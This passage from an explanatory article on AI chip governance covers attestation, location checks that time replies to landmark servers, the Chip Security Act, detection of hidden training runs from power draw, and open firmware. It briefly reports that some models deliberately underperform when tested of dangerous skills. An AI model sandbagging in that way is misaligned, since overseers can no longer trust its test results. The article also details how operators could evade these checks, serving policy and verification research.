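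The verifier must trust the chipmaker instead. The chipmaker certifies which keys belong to genuine chips, and it could certify a key held by an ordinary computer that signs whatever its owner wants. A regulator in the chipmaker's country may accept that risk, but a Chinese verifier checking an American company would have to trust certificates from Nvidia and either Intel or AMD, all subject to American law. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for verification that uses features built into chips.

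A truthful report can also fail to show how capable a model is. Ansari notes that developers can avoid limits on training by fine-tuning an existing model, by training a new model on the outputs of a larger one, or by using more computation when the model answers questions. Schnabl and colleagues point out that some models deliberately do worse when tested. For such a model, a signed low score on a test of dangerous skills would be genuine but misleading.

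The verifier might also change the question later, as critics feared Apple would do with its photo scanner. Attestation offers some protection because a new question needs a new program, which will have a different hash. A developer who inspects the approved programs will notice the change and can refuse to run the new version. If the law requires the developer to run whatever the regulator approves, the developer will still know what the regulator is asking but can't refuse.

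## Can a chip prove its location without becoming a backdoor?

To catch smuggling, a regulator needs to know which country a chip is in, which is a simpler fact than a workload report provides. Smugglers took an estimated 140,000 AI chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks. A server can estimate where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the response.

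### Timing a reply

The test uses a landmark, which is a server at a known and well-guarded place:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The landmark multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

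As in workload attestation, the random number rules out a reply prepared in advance, and the signature shows which chip answered. The landmark times the reply using only its own clock, so the measurement does not depend on the chip's clock.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond (ms). A 3 ms round trip allows an average of 1.5 ms in each direction, so the chip is at most 300 km away. It is probably closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs some of that time to sign its reply.

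An owner can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a round trip over fiber takes about 20 ms. A smuggler in China therefore cannot make a chip there reply to a Singapore landmark in 3 ms. An honest owner with a congested network might fail the test, but the landmark can repeat it and keep the fastest reply.

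The limit is looser if the signal doesn't use fiber, because radio waves travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light travels through fiber. Some financial traders already send orders through chains of microwave towers for this reason.

| Round trip | Greatest distance by fiber | Greatest distance by radio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 ms | 32 km (20 miles) | 48 km |
| 0.8 ms | 80 km (50 miles) | 120 km |
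| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

The test works poorly near a border. The Chinese city of Fuzhou is about 250 km from Taipei, so a 3 ms reply to a landmark in Taipei does not show which side of the Taiwan Strait the chip is on. A 1 ms reply would, but only a chip near Taipei can produce one. A second landmark in Fuzhou would not help, because an owner there could delay replies to it to make the chip seem far away. The verifier therefore needs landmarks close to the permitted data centers, and even those cannot show which side of a border a chip is on if its building is right beside the border.

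Estimates of the method's accuracy vary. Tim Fist, a former engineer, expected it to identify the country, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates 20 miles at best. Any of these would be accurate enough for Singapore.

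The weaker point is the chip's private key. If an owner extracts it, an ordinary computer near the landmark can answer in the chip's place while the chip runs in China. Attacks on trusted execution environments in 2025 showed that people with physical access can obtain attestation keys, though a smuggler would need a separate key for every chip sent abroad.

Owners can also rent chips to Chinese users over the internet without moving them, so every location report remains true. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this in November 2026 with rules on remote access. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that companies now need a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

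The location check gives nobody control over the chip. The verifier sends one short random number, the chip returns one signature, and the owner can block all other traffic on that channel. If a smuggler unplugs the chip or removes the software, the verifier gets no reply and knows which buyer to question. This partly solves the problem that owners can switch off any feature they control, provided that a law or contract requires them to keep replying. But the verifier discovers the loss only after the chip is gone, and the chip still works.

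### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed chips, at first wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up as well as track them. He told Reuters in the spring of 2025 that he planned a bill with rules for both. The Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced on 15 May, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

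Section 4(b) of the Senate's version, from Tom Cotton of Arkansas, left disabling chips as a subject for study, directing the Commerce and Defense Departments to examine "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips.

House members soon loosened the main requirement. A July redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and listed audits and company certifications as alternatives to electronic checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

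In June the bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga of Michigan, offered it as an addition to the annual defense bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, accepts any of these as a "chip security mechanism":

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations that every chip is accounted for, from an American company that controls the chips or another organization the Commerce Department considers reliable
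- timed replies to a landmark server, using software or firmware
- any other method that the department thinks can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern.

If the department chose audits, an exporter could therefore comply without adding anything to the chip. The June text also gave the department more discretion than the committee's version. In the March wording, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the final rule "includes" a duty to report any failure to confirm that a chip is where it should be. The June text changed "includes" to "may include". The June version also lets the department waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness and certain other conditions hold.

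Audits also have weaknesses. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the text calls them periodic rather than random, so an owner might know when to move chips back. The government would also have few people to carry them out, so companies would have to do most of the checking. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that writing regulations, processing licenses, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports would require ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

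By July, lawmakers were trying to put the act and two other measures aimed at China into the defense bill. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, approved the measures on 3 December. The next day, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that negotiators might release the defense package that week. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell whether the final text follows Huizenga's June version or restores the Senate's study.

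### Does the act repeat Clipper?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group, opposed the 2025 bill, arguing that it repeated the Clipper mistake. It said attackers who found a flaw in the location feature could use it to learn where governments, armies and hospitals keep their chips, or to break in and disable those chips. It saw the Senate's study as the first step towards a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that Clipper needed new hardware, read people's communications and used secret algorithms, whereas a location check needs only a software update, reads no data and runs in the open under company control.

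The flaw Matt Blaze found in Clipper in 1994 let users keep the government out. The equivalent flaw in a location check would let a smuggler fake a reply. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law wrongly says that Blaze's flaw allowed unauthorized access through Clipper's backdoor.

Its warning about a kill switch had a better basis in the bill then before Congress. The 2025 bill would have ordered a study of ways to alter diverted chips and made the department require any additional mechanism it judged appropriate. Huizenga's June text drops that study and changes "shall" to "may". But it still calls for an assessment of any method the department considers suitable for preventing "unauthorized use", which could include disabling a chip.

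The June wording of the act is weaker than the ban on kill switches that the Action Fund describes. It provides that nothing in the section may "be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that hinders a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device stop working outside a permitted area.) This means no one can claim that Congress ordered a kill switch, but it does not bar the Commerce Secretary from requiring one, and another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. A prohibition would state that the Secretary may not require such a feature under this or any other export-control authority.

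The same clause covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The word "meaningfully", which was not in the July 2025 draft, leaves room for a mechanism that adds a small risk, and any program that answers messages from a network adds some risk.

The text supports the Action Fund on hardware, because it cannot be read as requiring a location feature that needs physical changes to a chip. This also answers the Center's complaint about extra components. The important difference from Clipper, though, is that a location check decrypts nothing. The hardware difference is the least important, since a backdoor in software would be just as dangerous.

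The Action Fund has less support for its claim that location data stays with companies unless they have evidence of diversion or tampering. Huizenga's text lets the department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip the act covers, and require companies to supply the information. The department could also require a report if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, even if the cause is a broken cable.

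That record is the main target in this design because it gathers sensitive information in one place. A thief who stole it would learn who uses exported American AI chips and where, including any used by allied armed forces, but could not read anyone's data or stop any chip. The act exempts chips inside the United States, so the record would not have to list American military sites. But a maker may ship the same software everywhere, and a flaw in that software could still affect chips at those sites. The department could reduce the harm from a theft by recording only the country, or by keeping each company's records separate.

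### What the industry says it can build

Chipmakers' trade groups doubt that the technology is ready. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also pointed out that many data centers keep their machines off outside networks, so no landmark can reach them, although the bill would let those sites use audits instead.

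Foster gave a different account to *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026, according to a summary by Newsroom America. He said that Nvidia representatives had responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster is not neutral, since he cosponsors the bill, but his account fits other evidence. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Nvidia has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and working prototypes already run on its H100 chips. A prototype does not show how often the test would wrongly fail honest owners across millions of chips, which is the more serious form of the association's doubt.

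Nvidia's own product is better evidence than either side's statements. In 2025, the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, free and optional software for monitoring groups of chips. It is also available as open source, so customers can inspect the code. The software tracks the chips' health and uses server data and communication delays to judge whether the chips are at authorized sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs.

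On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the software mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States (neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee three days later. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the records are used in BIS audits.

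This moves Nvidia away from David Reber's standard of owner control. A neocloud can still remove Fleet Intelligence from its machines, but it may then lose its supply of chips. The pressure to keep the software comes from the sales contract, so there is no key that someone could steal and use to shut the machines down. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which supplies servers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would use the software if it helped customers get approval for GPUs.

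The software has gaps as an enforcement tool. Voltgrid News reports that the software's signed attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out the H100 and H200. Without a signature from the chip, the verifier has to rely on a computer that the operator controls. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

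Fleet Intelligence also collects more data than a location check needs. A landmark test needs only a signature and a time. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that chip operators already record power use and temperature, and that power patterns could reveal when a company is training a model. A neocloud required to run Nvidia's monitoring software may therefore disclose more about its business than the act's own timing method would require. Nvidia did not state in its announcement whether BIS will receive any of that data outside an audit.

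## Can large training runs be detected from outside the chip?

Location checks and workload attestation both fail if the owner extracts a chip's private key. A verifier can avoid that weakness by measuring the machines from outside. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, megawatts of electricity and weeks of continuous work, all of which are hard to hide.

Cloud companies already collect some of the evidence. Ansari lists what they record for billing and fraud detection: the type of chips each customer rents, the chip-hours used (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run), the power the chips draw and the amount of data they exchange. These records show the size of a job better than its purpose, and each company has them only for its own customers. A developer that uses its own data center generates no cloud records, so a verifier has to install meters there.

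### Why training leaves a rhythm

The chips training a large model usually work in lockstep. Each chip processes its own share of the data, the chips exchange results, and none starts the next step until the slowest has finished. Thousands of chips therefore draw full power and then ease off at the same time, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle using published measurements, with computing taking up 55–80% of each step and power falling by about 30% while the chips exchange results.

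Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' questions, has no such shared rhythm because requests arrive at random and the software adds new ones to a chip's workload as old ones finish. A large site's power draw fluctuates, but not at any one frequency.

Traffic between the chips also follows the training cycle. *Load Balancing for AI Training Workloads* (2025) describes it as symmetrical and uniform, with every machine sending the same amount of data over long-lived connections. But ordinary network equipment can miss the pattern. On the cluster described in *SAKURAONE* (2026), the switches' 60-second readings combined the traffic of every job passing through them and smoothed out bursts lasting less than a second.

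### Adding up the chip-days

Even without recognizing a rhythm, a verifier can limit hidden training by adding up chip time. American developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations from October 2023 to January 2025, as Rahman and Tajdari recount in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its top 16-bit speed. The number of chip-days in such a run is then:

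10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million

A training run that uses about 32,000 chips for 90 days draws about 22 megawatts for the chips alone, at 700 watts each. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat. A secret run is easier to hide inside a declared data center, because other work there can account for the power and heat.

The more chip time the verifier cannot explain, the larger the secret run can be. The table shows the most training that could fit into the unexplained time over 90 days, assuming the same speed per chip.

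| H100s at declared sites | 1% unexplained | 5% unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^23 operations | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

If 5% of chip time is unexplained, it hardly matters at a site with 10,000 chips, but across a million chips it is enough for a training run above 10^26 operations. Smaller gaps also add up over time. With 1% unexplained at a site with 100,000 chips, a developer could reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 290 days.

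### Reconciling declared work with measured totals

Baker and colleagues described in July 2025 how a verifier might close that gap with sensors outside the chips. The developer declares its jobs, and secure computers that both sides have vetted re-run random samples to confirm that the jobs took place. Power meters and other sensors then show how much the data center did in total. The verifier can compare the two in several ways:

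- Count the hours the chips were running and subtract the hours the declared jobs should have needed.
- Convert the electricity used into operations and subtract the declared operations.
- Compare each chip's pattern of power draw with the pattern its declared job should produce.

Counting chip-hours works only if the verifier knows how efficiently the developer uses its chips. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^26 operations and persuades the verifier that its H100s reach 40% of their top speed, when they actually reach 50%. The run finishes in 80% of the expected chip time, and the developer can use the other 20% for a secret run of 2.5 × 10^25 operations without exceeding the total the verifier expects. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the verifier assume something close to the best efficiency anyone could achieve. That puts honest developers with slower software under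 suspicion, so they suggest that the verifier help those developers speed up their software.

Electricity use is an unreliable measure of computation because the energy used per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found about a 25-fold range on an Nvidia A100. Most of it came from the number format, but changing the values being multiplied also nearly doubled the energy used. A developer could declare work that might need a lot of energy, run it in a way that needs less, and use the saved electricity for other computation. In their tests, this hid extra operations equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run. They calculate that the hidden amount could not exceed 116%. It can pass 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work.

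Kimpson and colleagues lower that ceiling to 5.9% by having the verifier re-run the declared work at a known clock speed, although no method for observing the clock speed is ready for use. They also assume that hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in two AI workloads they measured, and that the chip is never cold. Their results are for single A100s, not whole data centers. If the same fractions held for 100,000 H100s over 90 days, a 5.9% gap would allow 4.5 × 10^25 hidden operations, and a 41% gap would allow 3.2 × 10^26. However, the tests that reached 41% hid 8-bit integer arithmetic, which they do not consider a workable way to train a frontier model from scratch.

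Baker and colleagues also propose network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, including the small programs the chips receive. Secure computers would analyze the sample to check that the cluster ran the declared code and nothing else, but nobody yet knows how to do this analysis. The volume of data is another obstacle, because a tap between servers might have to handle 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links between chips inside a server are about ten times faster and use proprietary designs that outsiders would struggle to tap.

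Unlike a power meter, a network tap reads the developer's data. If the developer encrypts its traffic, the tap is useless without the keys. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing the keys only to computers that the developer supervises, or not using the chips' built-in encryption in normal operation. The first option is a small-scale version of key escrow, and the second leaves customers' data less protected, so network taps bring back objections that power meters avoid.

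### Recognizing training from its power draw

In April 2026, Ansari found no published study that gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Researchers have since begun to report these rates.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and trained a classifier to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart. Training was easiest to recognize at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's parameters. Memory speed limits that stage, so the chip briefly draws noticeably less power.

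Rahman and Tajdari instead used the chip's own readings of power, temperature, memory use and data transfer, taken once a second. A data center's owner could fake these readings, so they can't replace an outside sensor. But their experiment covered far more hardware, with 1,404 runs on nine kinds of GPU and up to eight GPUs at a time.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector only on permitted work and had it flag everything else, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how a cheater might disguise training. Kimpson tested the detector on one H200 running a small model of 168 million parameters. The tests included a day of recordings in which short episodes of training interrupted the inference.

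Those three studies measured individual machines. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a single meter on the power supply of a whole data center. Their detector follows the training cycle as it speeds up and slows down, and needs only two readings a second.

| Study | Normal conditions | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% of recordings sorted correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
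| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy, 3.1% false alarms | 43% detected |
| Kimpson | One alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated data center) | At least 96% of five-minute periods detected, 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute periods detected, but 87% of runs within a day |

An alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable on one chip, but 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 an hour at that rate. A verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once, which is reasonable when the target is a training run on thousands of chips.

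Kimpson's method can also fail without warning. If the owner secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording what permitted work looks like, the detector learns to accept training. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold was enough to make the detector miss every hidden run of one kind.

The classifiers separate training from scientific computing fairly well on individual machines. Rahman and Tajdari's data included 65 runs of scientific work, such as simulations of many bodies moving under gravity. A meter for the whole building is worse at telling them apart, because it detects any regular cycle, whatever the cause. A simulation that repeats every second could set it off, and so could inference that processes requests in large batches. Baker and colleagues suggest that owners move non-AI work to other kinds of chips or let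 the verifier re-run samples of that work.

Reinforcement learning is harder to detect. The model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training then adjusts the parameters to favor the better ones. Generating the answers is inference, so much of the run may look like ordinary service to users. None of the four studies lists reinforcement learning among its training workloads. The closest evidence comes from tests that mixed training with inference. Kimpson's detector caught every such episode, including some that lasted only five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, before they added a special rule, missed up to half of the recordings in which small updates were scattered among inference.

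A developer can also generate answers on one group of chips and update the model on another, and the first group might be indistinguishable from a commercial service. If each training step includes minutes of generation, the cycle is also far too long for the building-level detector, which searches for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. A rule could avoid separating generation from training by counting every operation used to develop a model, including those that generated answers. But the verifier would still have to find out which answers the developer used for training.

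### Smaller, scattered and disguised runs

Dividing a run among many sites makes each part harder to notice. With 20 sites, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 1,600 H100s at each for 90 days, so every cloud company involved would see a medium-sized customer. Rahman and Tajdari note that proposals for catching split runs rely on each company recognizing training on its own chips. The companies would also have to pool their findings, possibly across borders, to work out which parts belong together.

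As training becomes more efficient, the same result takes less computing, which leaves less to detect from outside. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed halves every eight months. If that continues, a result that now takes 32,000 chips for 90 days will take 8,000 chips in 16 months and 2,000 in 32 months. Baker and colleagues accept that measurement from outside suits a period when the models of concern still need enormous amounts of computing.

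A developer can disguise a training run, but this usually takes much more time or computation. The methods Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28–69%. Against the simulated building meter, the most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each step, which made learning less efficient. In a small experiment, training this way took 93% more computation to reach the same result. If that held for a large run, the developer would need about 62,000 chips instead of 32,000, and the extra chip time would be harder to explain.

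Batteries or other energy storage between the chips and the meter might hide the rhythm more cheaply, by smoothing out the power draw without slowing training. Data centers have a legitimate reason to install such equipment, since large swings in demand can strain the grid. The verifier could respond by moving the meter between the storage and the chips.

### What the measurements reveal

Power readings can expose secrets even though they contain no files. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the structure of neural networks, and even their parameters, from physical signals such as magnetic fields. In other work they cite, researchers reconstructed users' text from a record of which parts of a model had processed it.

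Traffic volume can reveal a model's size, because the updates that chips exchange grow with the number of parameters. The dates of a long training run give a clue to when a company will release its next model, and daily changes in inference traffic show the demand for the company's models. Cloud billing records also identify customers. Telephone records pose the same problem, since a list of who called whom, when and for how long can expose a person's private affairs even if it doesn't include what was said.

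How much information leaks depends on the meter's speed and position. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took ten million readings a second from one chip, which captures far more detail than two readings a second from a whole building. They found that cutting the rate 256-fold barely reduced their classifier's accuracy, so a verifier doesn't need the most revealing data. Baker and colleagues also propose keeping the sensors off the internet and letting both sides inspect the designs and take apart a random sample of devices. Inspectors would read the results only on site, with the owner watching.

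### Monitors that cannot touch the chip

A clamp-on power meter addresses Nvidia's main objection more completely than a feature inside the chip could. It cannot send commands to the processor, adds nothing to the firmware, and has no key that would unlock data or stop work. The owner can see the meter and remove it if the rule is repealed. An attacker who takes control of the meter could read or falsify its measurements but could not use it to control the chip.

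Some outside monitors need to be able to write to the machines they monitor, which makes sabotage possible again. For example, the network-tap design includes an optional check in which the tap fills a cluster's memory with data supplied by the verifier, to show that nothing else is stored there.

The objections about jurisdiction and misuse apply even to the simplest meter. A foreign data center would have to admit devices and inspectors that another government trusts, and someone would have to decide who sees the readings and what happens after an alarm. A verifier that keeps detailed readings could also use them later to answer questions the owner never agreed to. The owner would probably notice if the verifier replaced a slow meter with a faster one, but would not see a new analysis of old recordings.

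## Does open, auditable firmware remove the need to trust the maker?

Licenses, workload reports and location checks, unlike meters outside the chip, depend on the chip's firmware, which usually only its maker can read. Clipper's users couldn't inspect its cipher either, because the NSA kept it classified. Some designers of chip controls would publish everything, so that even a hostile government could examine the code. That answers the objection about secrecy, but a buyer also needs to know that the chip runs the published code and that nobody can replace it later.

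### The H20 accusation

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had slowed down to meet US export rules. The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely (Tang, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, 2025). It demanded an explanation and "relevant proof materials" (Xinhua, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

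Nvidia's public evidence could not settle the matter. In its August post, Nvidia recommended "independent validation" as part of good security but offered no firmware source code or outside audit. Buyers can test how a chip behaves, and they might catch it reporting its location by watching its network traffic, but a dormant off switch is much harder to find. If the command that triggered it were a secret 128-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

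The summons came about two weeks after Washington let H20 sales resume, so China may have had commercial or diplomatic motives. But a company with closed firmware can't disprove even an insincere accusation.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Such a disproof would have to start with the chip's root of trust, the small circuit and code whose correctness every later security check relies on. Two projects publish this part of the chip. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) explains that a root of trust is needed because a machine's own code can't be relied on to confirm that it is the right code.

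Google and its partners have developed OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust, under the stewardship of lowRISC, a British non-profit. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks with the first OpenTitan chip, made by Taiwan's Nuvoton, were on sale. lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks* (2026) adds that Google expected to use OpenTitan in its data centers later that year.

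Caliptra is more directly relevant to AI chips, because its designers intended it for data-center processors, including GPUs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), the project publishes its specification, circuit design and firmware, and anyone may contribute or build it into a product. A committee of the four founders decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so any three can overrule the fourth. All four are American companies, which would not reassure a Chinese regulator, though the regulator could inspect all of the published design and firmware.

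It is less clear which AI chips contain Caliptra. Microsoft reports "broad adoption", and SemiAnalysis predicted in the headline of *Caliptra* that the design would go into every data-center chip. A buyer can't determine from either statement what is in a particular processor. For that, the maker has to name the model and publish the hash of its firmware.

Outside testing has already improved OpenTitan. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes how the German laboratory worked with the design teams to test pre-production and production chips against strong attacks. The work led to several hardening measures that will benefit later production runs. Chips already in laptops keep their existing circuits, although new firmware can sometimes compensate for a weak circuit.

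Formal verification goes further than testing by proving mathematically that code or a circuit meets its specification. The open-source operating-system kernel seL4 has such a proof, and anyone can check it by computer. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that Nvidia also appears to have formally verified security code on its GPUs' small control processors. But a proof about closed code mainly reassures the company that can read the code.

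Even in an AI chip that includes Caliptra, most of the firmware would stay closed. Nvidia has published the source code of its Linux kernel driver since 2022, and its Fleet Intelligence software is open too. But it releases the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip and can access all of its memory, only as a compiled binary. AMD also combines an open Linux driver with closed GPU firmware. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) want companies to open such modules, and name Nvidia's system processor as an example.

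### From source code to a running chip

Suppose Nvidia did publish that firmware. An auditor would still have to connect the source code to the chip in the rack:

| Link | What an auditor can check | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published source | The code has no hidden command that the auditor can recognize | The auditor has not missed a subtle flaw |
| Reproducible build | Compiling the source gives exactly the file the maker released | The compiler adds nothing |
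| Signature | The maker approved that file | The maker has not signed a different file for someone else |
| Secure boot | The chip rejects altered files in tests | It also rejects them under physical attack |
| Attestation | The chip reports the expected firmware hash | The chip measures honestly and nobody has copied its key |
| Match with the design | Sampled chips have the published circuits | The other chips do too |

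Publication does not guarantee that anyone will spot a flaw. In 2006, the US government published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, as a standard. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept secret information that would let them predict its output. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention the suspicion that the NSA planted this weakness. They suggest that rival countries prevent a repeat by designing the most sensitive parts together and making each other justify every choice.

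In a reproducible build, the same source and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit. Developers have to remove accidental differences between builds, such as the build date. The maker's signature covers the file's hash, so it is also valid for a copy that the owner compiles. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting owners install firmware this way, without ever accepting a finished file from the maker.

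A valid signature doesn't prove that firmware is the version outsiders audited. A maker could sign a second version with a hidden command and send it to a single customer, whose chips would accept it. Makers could reduce this risk by listing every signed version in a public log and building chips that reject unlisted ones.

Secure boot can fail if the attacker has the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe how an attacker could load altered firmware and disturb the chip's voltage at the instant it checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without defenses against this, the check can wrongly pass.

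### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described how a compiler can hide an attack in a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler turns source code into the file that a machine runs. Thompson altered one so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. He then made a second alteration, so that the compiler added both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself, and deleted them from the compiler's source. The source code of both programs was now clean, but every new copy of the compiler carried the attack.

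Reproducible builds don't catch this, because everyone who uses the same bad compiler gets the same bad file. David A. Wheeler later developed a test that can. An auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler came from that source, the second result should match it bit for bit. The test misses an attack only if the unrelated compiler carries a matching one. The developers of seL4 avoid the problem on some processors, where their proof covers the compiled file as well as the source.

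Hardware has its own version of Thompson's problem. Engineers use design software, most of it closed-source, to turn a published circuit description into a physical layout, and a factory turns the layout into silicon. Either step could add something that isn't in the description.

### Comparing silicon with its design

A laboratory can check for such additions by stripping a chip layer by layer, photographing it with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the layout. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues tried this on four chips, after changing the design files in 40 places to imitate tampering. They found 37 of the changes, and the three they missed were all on the most modern chip, which used a 28-nanometre process introduced around 2011.

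AI chips are far harder to check. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and much finer features, and Nvidia doesn't publish its layout, so outsiders have nothing to compare the pictures with. Tampering can also leave the wiring unchanged. Georg Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that a factory could sabotage a circuit by altering only the trace chemicals in its transistors, which ordinary images don't reveal. Inspecting a small, open security processor made on an older process is much more realistic than inspecting the whole AI chip.

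The inspection destroys the chip, so a laboratory can examine only a sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000 and imaging some of those. A laboratory that examines one device in 1,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad device if 3,000 are bad and a 63% chance if 1,000 are bad, but only a 1% chance if ten are bad.

Testing a sample of chips can expose a plan to cheat on a large training run, because that would take thousands of altered chips. It offers little protection against a spy who wants to steal a model and may need only one. If ten chips were bad, the laboratory would have to destroy about a quarter of production to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them.

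Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to rely less on imaging. Designers could run the security logic on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, so the factory doesn't know where in the chip each function will sit. They could also use three processors from different makers and go with the output most of them agree on, so one dishonest factory cannot change the result.

### FlexHEG

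The most complete attempt to build a control that two rival states could both trust is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple devised the concept and developed it with James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann in a three-part report in April 2025 for ARIA, a British government research agency. The design seals each AI chip in a protective enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small open-source computer that checks what the chip does.

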